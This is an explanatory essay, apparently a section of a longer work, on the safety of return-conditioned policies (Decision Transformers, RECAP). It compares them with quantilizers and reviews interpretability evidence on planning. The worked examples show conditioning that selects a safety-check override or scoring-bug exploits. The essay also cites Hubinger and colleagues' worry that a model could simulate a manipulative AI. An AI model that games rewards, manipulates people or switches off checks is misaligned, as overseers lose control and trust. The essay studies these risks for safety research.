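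In a deterministic environment, conditioning on a return in the top 10% gives a 0.1-quantilizer over whole trajectories. The Alignment Forum post *safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares three ways of requesting a high return. A fixed target gives something like a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result. A target set at a percentile of past returns gives a quantilizer. Drawing trajectories with a bias proportional to exp(return) gives something much closer to an optimizer. Kumar and colleagues use the same exponential to choose targets.

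The difference can be very large. Suppose one episode in a million returns 20 and the rest return between 0 and 1. Conditioning on a return in the top 5% makes the rare episode at most 20 times as likely, or one in 50,000. Exponential weighting with a temperature of 1 raises its probability to more than 99%.

Conditioning each decision separately also loosens the limit. RECAP, the method used to train the π*0.6 robot policy, does this with its advantage labels. If 40% of the recorded actions in every state are labeled positive, conditioning on that label can make an action up to 2.5 times as likely. Over ten decisions, it can make a sequence of actions up to about 9,500 times as likely.

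### How chance breaks the limit

Suppose half of all episodes succeed by luck, whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent reaches a state where only one action, an override, leads to success, and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time. The probability of success, p, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so 1/p is just under 2. But every recorded success from that state followed the override, so the policy conditioned on success always takes it there, 100 times as often as the behaviour policy does. Over all episodes, use of the override rises from 0.5% to 50%.

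The successful recordings stay within the limit, since the override appears in about 1% of them, twice its share of the full data. The limit no longer holds when the policy runs, because half of the new episodes pass through the unlucky state, while very few of the successful recordings did. Russo warns against confusing the states in successful recordings with those the imitating policy visits, because imitation copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

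A short calculation shows where the factor of 100 comes from. If h is the history so far, conditioning multiplies the probability of action a by

P(E | h, a) / P(E | h)

The change in a trajectory's probability is the product of these factors. When transitions are deterministic, the chance of E after an action equals its chance at the start of the next step, so each numerator cancels the next denominator and the product is at most 1/p. When transitions are random, bad luck can lower the chance of E between an action and the next step, and the terms no longer cancel. In the example, the chance of success drops from 0.505 to 0.01 before the agent has done anything, and the next factor is 1/0.01 = 100. Further setbacks in the same episode could each add another large factor.

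The new policy is excellent when judged by reward, since it raises the success rate from 50.5% to 100%. This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. Russo also describes the method as conservative, but the size of the policy change in the unlucky state, which equals the action-influence there, is 99. This change adds only 0.98 to the total in his trust region, which weights each state by how often successful recordings visit it.

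So the method is conservative about losing reward, but it can still make rare behaviour common. This would matter if the override switched off a safety check. The policy would also depend on very little evidence, since a log of 1,000 episodes would contain only about five uses of the override.

A quantilizer avoids this problem if it ranks the actions available in each state. With q = 1/2, it takes the override at most 2% of the time in the unlucky state. The two methods also differ in the two-action example. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 always plays safe there because it ranks actions by expected utility, while a policy conditioned on a return of 3 always gambles. Conditioning on high returns is therefore not a general way to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one contributor says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

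### Ways past the limit

The limit on how much more likely a trajectory can become multiplies with each round. If each round conditions on the top 10% of new samples from the latest policy, a trajectory can become up to 100 times as likely after two rounds and up to a million times as likely after six. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* shows that, if the definition of success stays fixed, this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took, however rare those actions were.

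Strong guidance can have a similar effect without new data. Suppose an action taken 1% of the time always gets the "good" label, while every other action gets it half the time. Ordinary conditioning increases the rare action's share to 2%. Guidance with a weight of 10 raises the label's probability to the tenth power, which increases the share to 91%.

If no recorded episode achieved the requested return, p is zero and 1/p gives no limit. The policy's behavior then depends on how the network extrapolates.

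A critic trained by bootstrapping removes the limit for another reason. It can favour a trajectory nobody recorded. On the map with two roads, for example, an accurate critic favours the valley road followed by the bridge. A policy that follows the critic's gradient can even choose actions not in the log.

### Staying near the data as a safety measure

Some researchers see the similarity to imitation as a safety advantage. The Alignment Forum post illustrates this with two ways of generating a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a strange mixture of whiskers and fur. A generative model trained on real pictures and their captions produces a normal-looking cat. By analogy, an agent that imitates high-scoring human behaviour should get good results in normal ways.

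The post adds that human data can reflect values the reward omits. If people never knock over vases while doing a task, a model of their behaviour is unlikely to knock one over, even when doing so would raise the score. Learning from a fixed log also avoids dangerous experiments during training. The post presents these points as suggestive and proposes experiments to test them.

The argument depends on the data being safe and the network fitting them well. Many offline logs come from other trained agents, which may already have learned to exploit the reward. The post acknowledges that a model can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations and that harmful actions may differ only slightly from harmless ones.

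Imitation also prevents the agent from doing much better than the best people in the data. Further training on its own episodes can improve the agent, but *safety considerations for online generative modeling* warns that such an agent may eventually treat broken vases or deception as normal. Its author hopes that new behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. A commenter replies that a more capable model may generalize from less data and so change faster, and that existing models of this kind don't explore as humans do.

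One proposed safeguard is to keep the original human episodes as, say, half of the training data. This may help little if the target is high. Suppose 1% of the human episodes reach the target, compared with 50% of the agent's own. A policy conditioned on the target imitates the episodes that reach it, and about 98% of those would be the agent's own.

### Asking for too much

Conditioning on an extreme result selects for whatever tends to produce it, including errors in the reward. For example, in a deterministic environment, one recorded episode in 1,000 might exploit a scoring bug that always yields the requested score.

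| Honest episodes that reach the requested score | Exploits among the policy's episodes | Increase over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 10 times |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 909 times |

Every row obeys the 1/p limit. The limit is simply too loose to help when the user requests something very rare.

Hubinger and colleagues make a related argument about language models that predict text from the world. The most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was an exceptional human player in 1990, but a computer by 2022. Similarly, if a user conditions on a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, the model may predict that a powerful AI wrote it, possibly one trying to manipulate its readers. The model could do this without having examples of such an AI in its training data or being as capable itself, as long as it assigns some probability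 to one existing.

As an early sign of the problem, they report that a GPT-3.5 model continued an article about the future of AI with text attributing it to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence because the model had gone through instruction training, which they acknowledge may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

One remedy Hubinger and colleagues suggest is to ask for less. A developer could try increasingly unlikely requests, measure how performance changes, and stop when it no longer improves, because going further would add risk without any benefit. They like the Decision Transformer for this purpose because the user can request an exact level of reward, and they describe this use of it as effectively a quantilizer. But they consider it more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because the user can just as easily request far more reward than appears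 in its training data.

The stopping rule needs a measure of quality other than the reward, because in the table above the scores would keep rising while exploits replaced honest play. Asking for less also limits what the method can achieve. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning alone cannot safely produce anything beyond what some conceivable human society could do.

### Far-sighted labels and planning

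Another concern is that training on distant returns could teach a network to plan. The loss falls whenever the network predicts the recorded actions better, whatever computation it uses. In a small maze, the network can simply remember which turn went with which return. In a new position in a long puzzle, the best way to predict a high-scoring player's move may be to work out where each move leads. Return labels could encourage planning because they make the correct prediction depend on a distant result. Cloning a far-sighted expert could do so too, even without return labels.

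The Alignment Forum post describes a hypothetical model that reproduces human behaviour by planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world. A small internal change, from three steps to four, could then shift its behaviour in a direction people would not anticipate. The post argues that the result probably wouldn't look very strange, but accepts that generative training doesn't rule out a network with goals of its own.

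Planning in order to make a prediction is different from having a goal. Language models trained with human feedback might be predictors conditioned on something like "a helpful answer", or they might be agents that pursue reward. The two could behave identically during training, but changing the condition would change what a predictor does, while an agent might pursue the same goal under any condition. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that such training produces conditioned predictors.

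They describe two ways training could produce an agent instead. Training might turn the machinery that the network uses to predict agents into the process that chooses the network's own actions. Or storing a complicated condition might take more capacity than storing a simple goal and working out the rest. The second route seems less likely with return conditioning, because the condition is an input, so the network doesn't have to store it.

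Supervised training doesn't remove the concern. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning on text selected for high reward to be essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update. This fits Russo's result that the first step of such fine-tuning points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason for the fine-tuned model to keep the safety properties of a pretrained predictor if the new data differ greatly from the pretraining data.

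### Evidence from inside the networks

The clearest evidence on whether Decision Transformers plan is behavioural, and it mostly suggests that they plan little. They usually fail to stitch parts of different recorded trajectories into a better one, even when the log contains every step a planner would need. This doesn't prove they can't plan, because training never rewarded them for finding a better trajectory than the recorded ones.

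Studies of the networks' internal workings have used very small models. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) looked for circuits, groups of components that together perform a recognizable function, in a transformer trained on a grid world. The training data came from a PPO agent whose reward depended on how quickly it got past moving obstacles to the goal. When they requested a return of 0.3, the transformer got closer to 0.8, as Bloom confirmed in a reply to readers. An agent that planned its arrival time could have waited to get the lower return. But the data contained few examples of low positive returns, so the transformer had little opportunity to learn this.

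*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* introduces MemoryDT, a three-layer Decision Transformer that imitates an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent sees an instruction and goes to the matching object in one of two places. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* reports that the vectors representing the network's inputs (its embedding space) have extensive structure reflecting the grid world. This is evidence that the network represents its surroundings, but such a representation is useful for simpler rules as well as for planning. With only two destinations, the network could succeed by storing the instruction and following a learned route.

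*Planning Transformer* (2024) makes plans visible by adding them to the sequence as separate tokens. Researchers can plot a plan as a path on the map and see how much the network attends to it. Even with the plans turned off, the model scored 41 on a medium AntMaze task where the standard Decision Transformer scored 0, an improvement the paper attributes to a goal input and better tuning. Neither this result nor the visible plans show whether an ordinary return-conditioned transformer forms a plan internally.

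There is some evidence of planning ahead in other kinds of model. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) studied language models on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. When the models solved a problem, their internal representations contained some information about the next few decisions, but this information became less accurate as the number of steps grew. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) investigate planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning. None of these models is a return-conditioned policy, so we can't learn from them what return labels add.

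In a more direct experiment based on the label swap, researchers could train two identical networks on the same log, one with returns-to-go and one with next rewards, and test whether each network's internal activity predicts the states it will visit later. Successful prediction wouldn't be enough on its own, because a network that repeats a fixed routine also visits predictable states. The researchers would need to alter the network's internal representation of a later state and check whether its current action changes accordingly. They would also need to use mazes where the best route is new, so that the networks couldn't find it from a memorized association between actions and returns.
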